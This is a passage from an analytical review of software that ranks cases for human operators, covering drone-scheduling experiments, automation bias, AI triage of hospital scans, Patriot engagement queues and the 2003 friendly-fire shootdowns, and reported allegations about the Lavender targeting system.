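A display can influence which case the operator chooses without making the choice. It might show how much each case matters, warn of busy periods, or dim the cases that seem harmless. How much this could help depends on how well operators choose without it.

### Choosing when every value is visible

In the late 1970s, Sheridan and Tulga studied this with a simple computer game, described in *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*. Blocks moved across a screen towards a deadline, and taller blocks were worth more. Participants worked on one block at a time by holding a cursor on it. In most versions, a block that reached the deadline unfinished disappeared and earned nothing.

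In the basic version, a new block appeared in each of three rows every 20 seconds on average. Each block needed five seconds of work, so the load was 0.75. A block reached the deadline after 50 seconds. Three people played each version for 400 seconds.

| Version | Average load | Share of all value earned |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.75 | 92.9% |
| Values vary more between blocks | 0.75 | 92.9% |
| Blocks move 2.5 times as fast | 0.75 | 89.1% |
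| Blocks arrive a third more often | 1.0 | 80.2% |
| Each block takes twice as long | 1.5 | 65.0% |

These are shares of everything that appeared, and at a load of 1.5 nobody could have earned all of it. Sheridan and Tulga therefore also compared people's choices with those of a computer model, which worked out the best order for the blocks on the screen, started on the first, and recalculated whenever a new block appeared. When the model planned ahead, it earned slightly more than people did, and when it largely ignored the future, it earned slightly less. In preliminary trials, Tulga and Sheridan (1977) had found that people's choices closely resembled those of an optimal model, except that people skipped moves that required a quick change of strategy.

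In some runs the model did best when it gave later blocks slightly less weight. Suppose there is just enough time to finish a minor block that is about to expire and then an important one. If a second important block appears while the player is working on the minor one, the player may miss one of the important blocks because of the time spent on the minor one. Sheridan and Tulga conclude that when people have too much to do and new short deadlines constantly appear, they should mostly do the most important task first and ignore which deadline is closest. This is the opposite of the earliest-deadline-first rule, which also did badly under overload in the five-boat example.

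Participants reported a heavier workload as the load rose, but only while they could keep up. Once they fell behind, their ratings dropped, as though they cared less as their results got worse (Sheridan, 1983, *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management*). Software that used such ratings to set the pace might therefore send more cases to an operator who had already given up on part of the queue.

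Choosing was easier in the game because the height of a block always showed its value correctly. A drone operator has only an estimate of what each case is worth, and may also have to guess how busy the next ten minutes will be. A scheduling aid could be more useful under those conditions.

### An aid that made busy operators worse

Cummings and Mitchell (2007), in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested four displays in the simulated strike mission described earlier, with three people using each display. Each of the four aircraft had to hit its targets within fixed time windows. The manual display listed the times in a table, and the passive display showed them on a coloured timeline. The active display also highlighted periods when two or more aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended which target to postpone. The super-active display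 armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected.

Participants could ask a simulated commander to postpone a target. The commander almost always agreed to requests made 15 minutes ahead and never agreed to those made at the last moment. Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events (such as new threats or targets) and one with 13.

With seven events, the four displays produced similar scores. With 13, people who used the active display did significantly worse than the other three groups. The overall effect of the display fell just short of significance (p = 0.076), and in groups of three a single weak participant can lower the average a lot. But the participants' behaviour suggests a reason for the low scores, which Cummings and Brzezinski (2010), in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*,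 trace to requests for delays. People with the active display made more than twice as many, on average, as those without automated support.

Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee (2007), in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, offer an explanation. The display highlighted all conflicts predicted within the next 15 minutes in the same way, although predictions for the first five minutes were much more reliable than later ones. The aid also didn't warn participants when postponing one target would create a new conflict or make the aircraft late for its next target. Participants often kept asking for the same delay until they got it, while other aircraft needed attention.

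A conflict meant only that the operator would be busy, and they might still manage everything. An aircraft due to arrive late would miss its target unless the operator intervened. The timeline highlighted conflicts but showed a late arrival only as a small misalignment between two marks, which was much harder to notice. Cummings and colleagues think this started a vicious circle. Delay requests added work, busier operators relied more on whatever stood out, and the highlighted conflicts prompted more requests.

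Overloaded participants used two strategies. One participant concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that temporarily neglecting some aircraft works better than trying to watch them all. This fits the scheduling results on overload, although two participants' results are only an illustration.

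Their evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it, is less convincing. The commander sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and participants with the super-active display destroyed more cancelled targets than those with the passive or active one, but so did participants with the manual display, who fired every weapon themselves. The differences between displays were not significant. Only eight such errors occurred in the whole experiment, seven of them in the busier sessions, so overload is at least as good an explanation.

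### Showing one schedule or all four

The team then redesigned the active display, replacing the highlighting with dashed outlines and giving each aircraft a small diagram called StarVis. Triangles on the left side of a rectangle showed late arrivals, and those on the right showed conflicts, with taller triangles for more targets. Ticking a target showed in yellow what would probably happen if the commander postponed it. According to Brzezinski and Cummings (2006), in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, the team also added a bar to all versions showing how likely the commander was to agree.

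StarVis came in two versions. The local version showed how a delay would affect the schedule of the aircraft concerned, and the global version showed the effects on all four aircraft. Fifteen students and young professionals each used one version or a plain timeline. Those with the local version did best, although in theory the global version should lead to better decisions, because a conflict always involves at least two aircraft. The table gives p-values for each comparison.

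| Comparison | Performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Local better than timeline alone | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Local better than global | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Global different from timeline alone | 0.903 | 0.775 |

With the global version, one tick could make triangles appear on all four diagrams, and the operator had to combine them to decide whether the delay was a good idea. People switched ticks on and off about 18 times on average with the global version and nine times with the local one. They also reported a heavier workload with the global version, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

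The two columns of the table are not independent evidence, because the researchers inferred situation awareness partly from missed targets and flights through threat areas, which also lowered the performance score. The score also penalized excessive delay requests, which partly explains why people who made more requests scored lower (r = −0.58). The local version's advantage is harder to explain by this penalty, because it remained when Cummings and Brzezinski adjusted for the number of requests.

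The best performers concentrated on late arrivals, so the team removed conflicts from the diagram, leaving a simple bar chart of late arrivals called BarVis. Brzezinski, Seybold and Cummings compared it with StarVis and with no diagram in *Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* (2007). StarVis produced the best performance and the lowest reported workload. Performance with BarVis was lower but stayed steady as the pace increased. Conflicts were therefore worth showing, and the first aid's problems came more from overemphasising them and showing too little about the consequences of a delay.

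A referral queue could use the same idea. If an operator was about to open boat C's case, the display could warn that boat E's case would expire during the review. An operator can quickly take in one consequence of one choice. A table showing how each possible choice affects every waiting case would contain more information, but it might work no better than the global StarVis.

Aids also take time to check. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a US Air Force experiment in which people planned routes for one or three simulated aircraft. They took longer when automation was high because they had to verify an imperfect aid's suggestions. In later experiments, people worked faster when two consecutive tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A forced queue combines a highly automated task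 with a less automated one, since software picks the case and a person answers it. It is uncertain whether the finding applies to such queues, because the tasks in those experiments involved assigning and routing aircraft rather than judging pictures.

### How a rank can change the answer

A displayed rank can direct attention, so the operator opens the top-ranked case sooner and the lowest-ranked one later or never. It may also bias the operator's answer once a case is open, if the operator treats a high rank as evidence that the boat is hostile.

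A high rank is sometimes evidence that a boat is hostile, but none of the rankings of the five boats follows the probability of hostility exactly. The threat list ranks boat D above boat E because missing D would do so much harm, even though E is 12 times as likely to be hostile. The list sorted by the value of an answer is even more misleading about hostility, because it ranks C first although C is probably harmless.

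Suppose an operator would normally recognise 90% of hostile boats like C and wrongly call 10% of harmless ones hostile. Seeing C at the top of the list doesn't change how well the operator sees the picture, but it makes them call the boat hostile on less evidence, so these figures rise to 96% and 22%. The expected loss after the answer rises from 10 to 16.6, and the value of asking falls from 20 to 13.4. Showing the operator a correct ranking would thus lose about a third of the value on which C's rank was based.

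An operator who knew what the rank meant could avoid this mistake. But if the rank was based on the probability of hostility and the operator took it into account, combining the operator's answer with the software's estimate would cause the double counting that Muesing warns about.

### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

*Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) provides the best evidence that one effect can occur without the other. In a simulated air-defence task, 27 experienced US Navy users had to monitor the airspace on a crowded display and respond to serious threats. Software continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

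The users spot-checked the software's ratings rather than simply trusting them. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be serious threats, but they responded to threatening aircraft about 25% sooner than with an ordinary display. The ranking therefore seems to have changed where users looked much more than how they judged the aircraft.

This is encouraging for threat-ranked queues, with some reservations. The participants were experienced, and less experienced operators might check less. Dimming is also a mild form of ranking. It separates more threatening aircraft from less threatening ones without singling out the most dangerous, and the dimmed aircraft stay on the screen. By contrast, an operator working through a long list may never reach the cases at the bottom, and so couldn't spot-check them. The average gain in speed is also little guide to what happens when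 the software wrongly dims a dangerous aircraft. Dimming draws attention away from the aircraft, which could delay a response even if the user would judge it correctly after looking.

### When the first option is wrong

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied wrong recommendations more directly in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people had to decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only supplied information about the possible pairings. Of the other three, one ranked the pairings, one listed the best few and one recommended a single pairing. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

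People decided faster with reliable advice than without an aid, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy. In the 80% condition, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with the three aids that ranked or recommended options than with the one that only gave information. In the 60% condition, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong. A likely reason for the difference is that people check a usually reliable ranking less, so they are less prepared for its mistakes. Improving the ranking in a referral queue could therefore make each remaining error more harmful, even while reducing the number of errors.

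The experiment shows that a wrong ranking can worsen the final decision, but it doesn't cleanly separate attention from judgement, because choosing an option from the list was itself the decision. Someone who picked the wrong pairing may have examined the right one and rejected it because of its rank, or may never have looked that far down. The difference matters in a referral queue, where an operator who opens a harmless boat first loses only some time if they then judge it correctly.

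Wickens, Clegg and colleagues draw a related distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associating wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. They examine each kind of error when it first occurs after a run of correct advice. A harmless boat at the top of a threat list is wrong advice. A hostile boat near the bottom is closer to missing advice, since nothing prompts the operator to look at it.

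Missing advice may do more harm than false alarms. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but did significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. They tended to do worse with automation prone to misses than with automation prone to false alarms, though the difference was marginal. A false alarm at least prompts the controller to look at the aircraft concerned.

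To separate a rank's effect on attention from its effect on judgement, researchers would have to vary each picture's displayed rank and its position in the referral queue independently. They could show the same pictures in random order, with randomly assigned ranks beside some of them. If operators were more likely to call the same boat hostile when it had a high rank, regardless of its position, the rank would be biasing their judgement. Recording how soon operators opened each picture in an open queue would measure the rank's effect on attention. Comparing answers at the top and bottom of an ordinary ranked list would not be enough, because the boats differ and operators reach the bottom later, when they may be tired or short of time.

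## Hospital image queues reordered by software

Hospitals use software that examines each scan soon after it arrives and either moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue or marks them with an alert. The FDA has cleared more than 87 such programs, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The people reading the images are professionals, unlike most participants in the simulator experiments. The hospital also usually finds out later which patients were ill, including those the software ranked low.

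### A faster report but no faster diagnosis

The best evidence comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested at five NHS trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024.

In the LungIMPACT trial, software called qXR analysed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could always see what it had marked. On randomly chosen weekdays at each site, it also sent an alert as soon as it detected a possible abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray first. The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), describes the timing of this information as the only difference between the groups. The trial therefore tested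 the effect of order separately from that of the software's findings, which most of the display experiments could not do.

| Median time from X-ray | Without alerts | With alerts | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
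| To start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

(A CT scan combines many X-ray images into a detailed picture of the chest. The ratios compare geometric means, which a few very long waits distort less than ordinary averages.)

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but diagnosis took about six weeks with or without prioritisation. Even if diagnosis had also come 13 hours sooner, the wait would have been only about 1% shorter. The trial could not have detected such a small change, because it was designed to detect a reduction of ten days. The confidence interval allows for a diagnosis roughly a week earlier or later, so the data rule out only a large effect, although Woznitza and colleagues write that the trial showed "conclusively" that prioritisation had no impact on the time to diagnosis.

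The 13 hours may also overstate what a hospital would gain by using alerts every day. Because X-rays typically waited one or two days, those from alert days probably shared a queue with those from other days. An alert could then move a patient ahead of someone in the comparison group, widening the gap between the groups. The same effect would exaggerate any benefit for diagnosis, so it can't explain why none appeared.

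A more likely explanation is that patients then joined another queue, for CT scans. Reordering the first queue did not add scanners or appointments. English guidelines call for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but the national median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025. In the trial, 241 patients had a CT within 72 hours with alerts and 236 without.

The figures for CT scans are harder to interpret. The median time to CT was longer than the median time to diagnosis because many patients had a scan weeks later for unrelated reasons. Woznitza and colleagues therefore also looked at scans within 14 days of the X-ray, and found a median of eight days in both groups. But more patients had one of these early scans with alerts (about 3.4%) than without (3.0%). That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the trial had randomised individual patients, but it randomised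 days, so the evidence is weaker. Still, alerts may have led to a few more early scans without a detectable effect on diagnosis.

An earlier trial suggests that immediate reporting and same-day CT scans can speed up the diagnosis. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) compared immediate reporting with reporting within 24 hours at one London hospital. In half-day sessions chosen at random, radiographers reported each X-ray before the patient left, and the hospital offered a same-day CT scan to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. In the other sessions, they reported within 24 hours. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without (p = 0.03).

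Yet the median reporting times differed by only about an hour, because the slower group usually got its reports within an hour anyway. Most of the month saved must have come from reaching patients while they were still in the building and could go straight to the scanner. The trial included only 49 people with lung cancer, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but saving an hour while patients were still there seems to have helped more than saving 13 hours did in LungIMPACT.

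### Disagreements and missed cancers

In LungIMPACT, the results from the qXR software differed from the final report on at least one finding for 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Many of these differences had little to do with cancer, since qXR checks for 29 kinds of abnormality. The rate might have been higher if the reporters had not seen the software's markings first.

Specialists reviewed 26,505 of the disputed X-rays and found something that needed action on 4,994 of them, or 19%. The paper's abstract gives the number as 6,750, but that includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. On the disputed X-rays, the software wrongly reported a finding about five times as often as it missed one.

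False alarms add cases to the front of the queue. The software marked an opacity, a cloudy patch on the lung, on at least 19,215 X-rays, about a fifth of the total, but only 0.6% of all the X-rays led to a diagnosis of lung cancer. If every opacity set off an alert on the relevant days, people with cancer shared priority with many others.

The software also missed 55 of the 558 people with lung cancer. It found nothing abnormal on their X-rays, so those X-rays would not have triggered an alert. Human reporters found something abnormal on 22 of them, and these patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days. The median was 38 days when both the software and the reporter found an abnormality, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Neither the software nor the reporter found an abnormality on the other 33 X-rays, and those patients were diagnosed after a median of 177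 days.

Staff saw the abnormalities in the 22 cases at the time only because they kept reading past the flagged X-rays to the back of the queue. No change of order would have helped the remaining 33 patients, because the staff's reading was wrong too.

### Why the benefit depends on load

Reordering may help more when doctors can act on a report immediately. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, can kill quickly, and treatment can begin soon after diagnosis. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 scans for suspected embolism at the University of Chicago, 4,694 from before the hospital introduced triage software and 6,558 from after. The researchers compared reporting times for the 1,683 scans that showed an embolism, and used a queueing model to predict how much time the software would save.

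| | Mean time to report before | After | Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The saving in working hours was significant (p = 0.004), while the one at other times was not (p = 0.345).

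The likely reason is the difference in load. These radiologists also read other kinds of scans, and a new scan arrived every 2.17 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. An average scan took about 6.17 minutes to read, so with three radiologists on duty the load was about 0.95 in working hours and 0.64 at other times. In the simple queueing model, extended to three radiologists, the average wait under first-in-first-out is about 35 minutes at the higher load and 2.4 minutes at the lower one. Moving a scan that shows an embolism to the front therefore saves most of a long wait in working hours but very little time outside them.

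Small changes in staffing can greatly change how much time the software saves. According to the model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would reduce the saving to almost nothing. With one fewer radiologist at night and slightly fewer scans arriving, the software could save nearly an hour. In 2023, Thompson and colleagues reported that their earlier model also showed a smaller benefit with two radiologists than with one.

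This may explain why studies of similar software disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite one that found a saving of 7 minutes, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and another that found a statistically significant saving of 12 minutes. In a third study, of clots found on scans taken for other reasons, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. A hospital that already reads every scan within minutes could gain nothing from the same software.

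Waiting times also depend on how many scans the software flags. If it flags none or all of them, everyone waits in order of arrival. In the Chicago model, the time saved for patients with an embolism rose as the software flagged more scans, then levelled off and fell as false alarms filled the front of the queue.

The close match between prediction and observation is less impressive than it looks, because the hospital's records did not show how many radiologists were available. The department usually had three or four, and the predictions in the table assume three. The model also predicts the time saved much better than the total time. Adding the average 12 minutes for reading an embolism case to the calculated waits predicts a report in under 50 minutes during working hours and about 15 at other times, but the observed averages were 69 and 45. Something besides the queue and the reading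 was taking 20 to 30 minutes, and reordering would not shorten it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers had to exclude 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original set, because the recorded end of the scan came after the report. Staff entered the scan times by hand, so some of the remaining times may also be wrong. The period after the software arrived included the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have changed the hospital's work. One saving was significant and the other wasn't, but the difference between them, about 19 minutes, has a confidence interval of roughly −2 to 41, which includes zero. The case that load matters rests more on queueing theory than on the Chicago data.

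### The patients no program looks for

A program that moves patients with one disease up the queue makes other patients wait longer. Mastrianni and colleagues, at the FDA, modelled what happens when several programs reorder the same queue. Their main example is a queue of brain scans that may show any of three emergencies: a blocked large artery, a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding under the brain's outer lining) or a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain). One program checks for blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhages. No program checks for subarachnoid haemorrhages, even though the researchers rank them as more urgent than subdural ones in their model.

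Suppose one radiologist takes 30 minutes per scan on average, the load is 0.8, and each scan is finished before another is started. All flagged scans form a single group. The mean waits below are calculated from the paper's figures for the frequency of each condition and the accuracy of each program, using the formula applied to the unreliable flag on the coastal patrol.

| Condition | No software | Program for blocked arteries only | Both programs |
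|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 min | 33 min | 38 min |
| Subdural haemorrhage | 120 min | 126 min | 37 min |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 120 min | 126 min | 139 min |

The second program greatly helps patients with subdural haemorrhages and delays those with blocked arteries by only five minutes. But it more than triples the delay that the software causes for patients with subarachnoid haemorrhages, from 6 minutes to 19. A study that measured only the two targeted conditions would find a large benefit and miss this harm.

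The two programs together flag about 23% of scans. Flagged scans wait 29 minutes on average and unflagged scans wait 147, so a patient whose blocked artery the program misses waits an average of 27 minutes longer than without any software.

Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhages wait slightly less than this because the program for subdural haemorrhages examines the same type of scan and sometimes flags theirs by mistake. Mastrianni and colleagues found that if the program raised enough false alarms, these patients would save time instead of being delayed, while patients with subdural haemorrhages would lose part of their advantage. A more accurate program can therefore lengthen the wait for patients with a condition it was not built to find.

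Hospitals could also rank the alerts, putting suspected blocked arteries ahead of suspected subdural haemorrhages. With the same figures, patients with blocked arteries would wait about four minutes less, and those with subdural haemorrhages about one minute more. Ranking the alerts would not shorten the wait for unflagged scans.

These delays are predictions. Mastrianni and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations but had no hospital records to test the model against. They also had to guess what share of the scans belonged to each type, and they assumed a single radiologist, which makes the effects larger than in a department with several. Such delays would be hard to observe because a hospital would have to identify every urgent condition in the queue and record when each scan arrived and when someone opened it.

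### What applies to a referral queue

Load should have the same effect on the coastal patrol. With four drones, even a perfect ranking could save very little time, but with nine it could cut most of a six-minute wait for the cases at the front. A test on a quiet day would therefore be a poor guide to a busy one, and any claim about the time saved would have to include the operator's load.

Software that orders vehicle referrals would probably also harm cases outside its scope, as it does in hospital queues. A program that ranks boats by how likely they are to be hostile would move a drifting boat with an injured crew down the queue. Adding a second program to look for smugglers would move it down further. The rescue could then come too late even if both programs met their accuracy targets.

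Patrols at sea can also face bottlenecks after the operator replies. If the only interceptor is an hour away, a reply that comes 30 seconds sooner makes little difference to when the interceptor arrives. But if the drone is about to turn for home, those 30 seconds could decide whether it keeps the boat in view. The London trial suggests that designers should look for moments when a reply can still lead to immediate action, rather than try to reduce the average reply time.

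However, staff normally read every scan eventually, so hospital results provide little evidence about cases that nobody ever answers. A low-ranked referral in an overloaded queue could face a worse delay than those predicted for unflagged scans, unless the system limits how long a case can wait.

Deadlines are also much longer in the lung cancer studies. Scotland's pathway aims for a diagnosis by day 21 and treatment by day 42, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*. A delay of a few hours uses up little of that time, while one minute would use up boat E's whole deadline. The embolism and stroke queues are closer to the drone operator's, but their waits still run to tens of minutes.

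Scans also arrive more predictably than referrals might. In Chicago, the gaps between scans closely matched the pattern expected of random, independent arrivals, whereas vehicles may all request help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Hospital software also sorts easy images as well as hard ones, but a referral queue contains mainly the cases that the vehicles' software could not settle. Software that detects 90% of embolisms across all patients might do much worse on a set of hard cases.

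Finally, the hospital studies measure the software's accuracy on patients who had no reason to deceive it, so they can't show how well a ranking would work against an opponent. A smuggler who learned which features raised a boat's rank could remove them, or send decoys that had them to keep the operator busy while the real boat passed.

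## Engagement queues and ranked target lists in military use

The to-be-engaged queue in Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, ranks aircraft and missiles by threat and shows the crew how many seconds remain to fire at each one. The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for the crews, explains most of the queue's ordering rules. The Army has changed the software since then, so the manual is not proof of the order a battery used in later wars.

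### How Patriot orders its targets

The software first classifies each radar track as friendly, hostile or unknown. If a track replies correctly to an encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, the software classifies it as friendly. Otherwise it adds points for friendly signs, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and subtracts them for hostile ones, such as jamming. Friendly tracks never enter the engagement queue. Hostile tracks can enter it, but unknown tracks can only where commanders have allowed free fire.

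The software gives each remaining track a threat category, which is the priority of the most important place it threatens, where 1 is the highest. It also computes the time to last launch, which is the time the target needs to reach that place minus the missile's flight time. If this is negative, the target could arrive before a missile could stop it.

Targets that the operator has already ordered the battery to engage come first, in the order of those commands. The rest follow by threat category. Within a category, those with less than ten seconds left to launch come first, most urgent at the top. Next come those with more time, shortest missile flight first, and then those with negative times. Here are five invented tracks in that order:

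| Track | Threat category | Time to last launch | Missile flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 8 s | 45 s |
| W | 1 | 60 s | 22 s |
| X | 1 | 40 s | 30 s |
| Y | 1 | −5 s | 20 s |
| Z | 2 | 4 s | 25 s |

Patriot combines several rules from the five-boat example. It sorts by threat, then by earliest deadline for the most urgent cases, then by something like shortest job first, where the job is the missile's flight rather than the operator's review.

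Putting threat before time can make the operator miss a target that could have been stopped. Z has the nearest deadline that the battery can still meet, yet it comes last, behind Y, which may already be impossible to stop in time. If all five are in range and the operator takes two seconds over each, the operator reaches Z after eight seconds, four seconds too late. If the operator instead skipped Y and took the others in order of deadline, they would deal with all four in time.

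Patriot's order makes sense if no gain in category 2 could justify any risk in category 1. The manual warns that the priorities are only ranks, so a place with priority 2 isn't three times as important as one with priority 6. Commanders therefore don't have to score a headquarters and a bridge on the same numerical scale, but the software can't weigh a small risk to one against a large risk to the other.

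When the queue is full, a new target enters only if it outranks the lowest-ranked target, which then drops off. The software also removes any target that it predicts a missile could no longer intercept within the battery's sector.

This is an open queue, because the operator can see the list and fire at a target lower down. The software re-sorts the list every second, but the screen keeps the old order until the operator presses a switch. A target number blinks when the order shown is out of date from that point down. Holding the old order probably stops the list from shifting while the operator is reading it, but an operator who ignores the blinking will work from an old ranking.

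### A queue sorted for firing

Patriot has two modes with opposite defaults. In semiautomatic mode, the battery fires only when the operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator intervenes. The manual recommends automatic mode because the Army expected future conflicts to be intense. Both modes are still available, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

A target must stay on the queue for at least the operator override time before the battalion's computer engages it automatically. The crew can set this time between 0 and 30 seconds, and it runs separately for each target. If six targets enter the queue together, an operator with the longest setting has an average of five seconds to check each one. With a setting of zero, the operator has no guaranteed time to check any of them.

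The queue's order is also awkward for checking whether targets are hostile, because the threat category reflects what a target threatens, not the software's confidence that the target is hostile. A track that barely qualified as hostile can rank as high as one that is unmistakably hostile. As with the five boats, this matters more when the system acts by itself than when it waits for the operator.

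Patriot handles some uncertain tracks separately. If the radar detects a certain kind of jamming, an alert prompts the operator to compare two traces on the screen and say whether the track is genuine. If the operator doesn't answer, the software keeps its own classification and repeats the alert every minute. These alerts are therefore full referrals with a default action. The manual advises operators who get too many alerts to switch them off and claims that this does not degrade the system. If so, the operators' answers added very little.

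### The friendly-fire inquiries of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado descended towards its base, the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery's crew fired after having about a minute to decide.

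The inquiry found faults at almost every step before the launch. The Army had programmed the software with very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, most likely because of a power loss that the cockpit did not show. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice at recognising false alarms.

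US Central Command put more of the blame on the aircraft. Its officials said that the failed transponder had caused the misidentification, and its investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The two findings are compatible, since a working transponder would have prevented the launch and narrower criteria might have too. Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister who presented the inquiry to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame and listed the wide criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the transponder (Caplin, 2004).

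This account describes a classification error. The British summary doesn't mention the queue or how many other targets were on it. If the Tornado was the only target, no ordering rule could have made a difference. If there were others, an apparent missile seconds away from the battery belonged near the top, so even a correct ordering rule could have put the friendly aircraft first.

Classification and timing are harder to separate. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is approaching has good reason not to wait. The wrong classification made the aircraft a target and gave the crew a false deadline, which left them little time to discover the mistake. A referral queue could fail in the same way if the software used a doubtful classification of a boat to calculate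 how soon the operator had to answer.

A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The board's public summary doesn't describe the queue in either case. The board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of these incidents, so an ordering error can't be ruled out for the F/A-18.

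The board explained why even rare errors were dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the software had recognised all nine but mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of the 13 objects it labelled as missiles, or nearly a third, would have been friendly aircraft. An error rate that seems negligible per flight can therefore make the top of a threat list quite unreliable.

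The board described the system as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. But operators also need the skills to use that control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

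John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, later examined the Patriot system's history in *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He attributes the friendly-fire deaths to a mixture of human and machine failures, which fits the Tornado case. The Army reported changing hardware, software and procedures after the war (U.S. Army, 2004). But it may be difficult to give crews more time to think. A Patriot officer told AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, that crews may have only 30 seconds to decide.

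### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public allegations about ranked lists of people concern Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023. Fortune (2024) relays an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, based on several Israeli intelligence sources. According to those sources, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point, although the system was only about 90% accurate.

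The score as described measures resemblance, not how much harm a person might do or how much a human check would improve the decision. It determined who was on the list, but an analyst could have worked through the names by score, by location or in some other order.

Staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, according to the same investigation, as relayed by Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*. They reportedly didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen the person. Under the decision theory described earlier, such an approval gives the system authority to act but adds almost no information. If 90% accuracy meant that one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would wrongly include 3,700 people.

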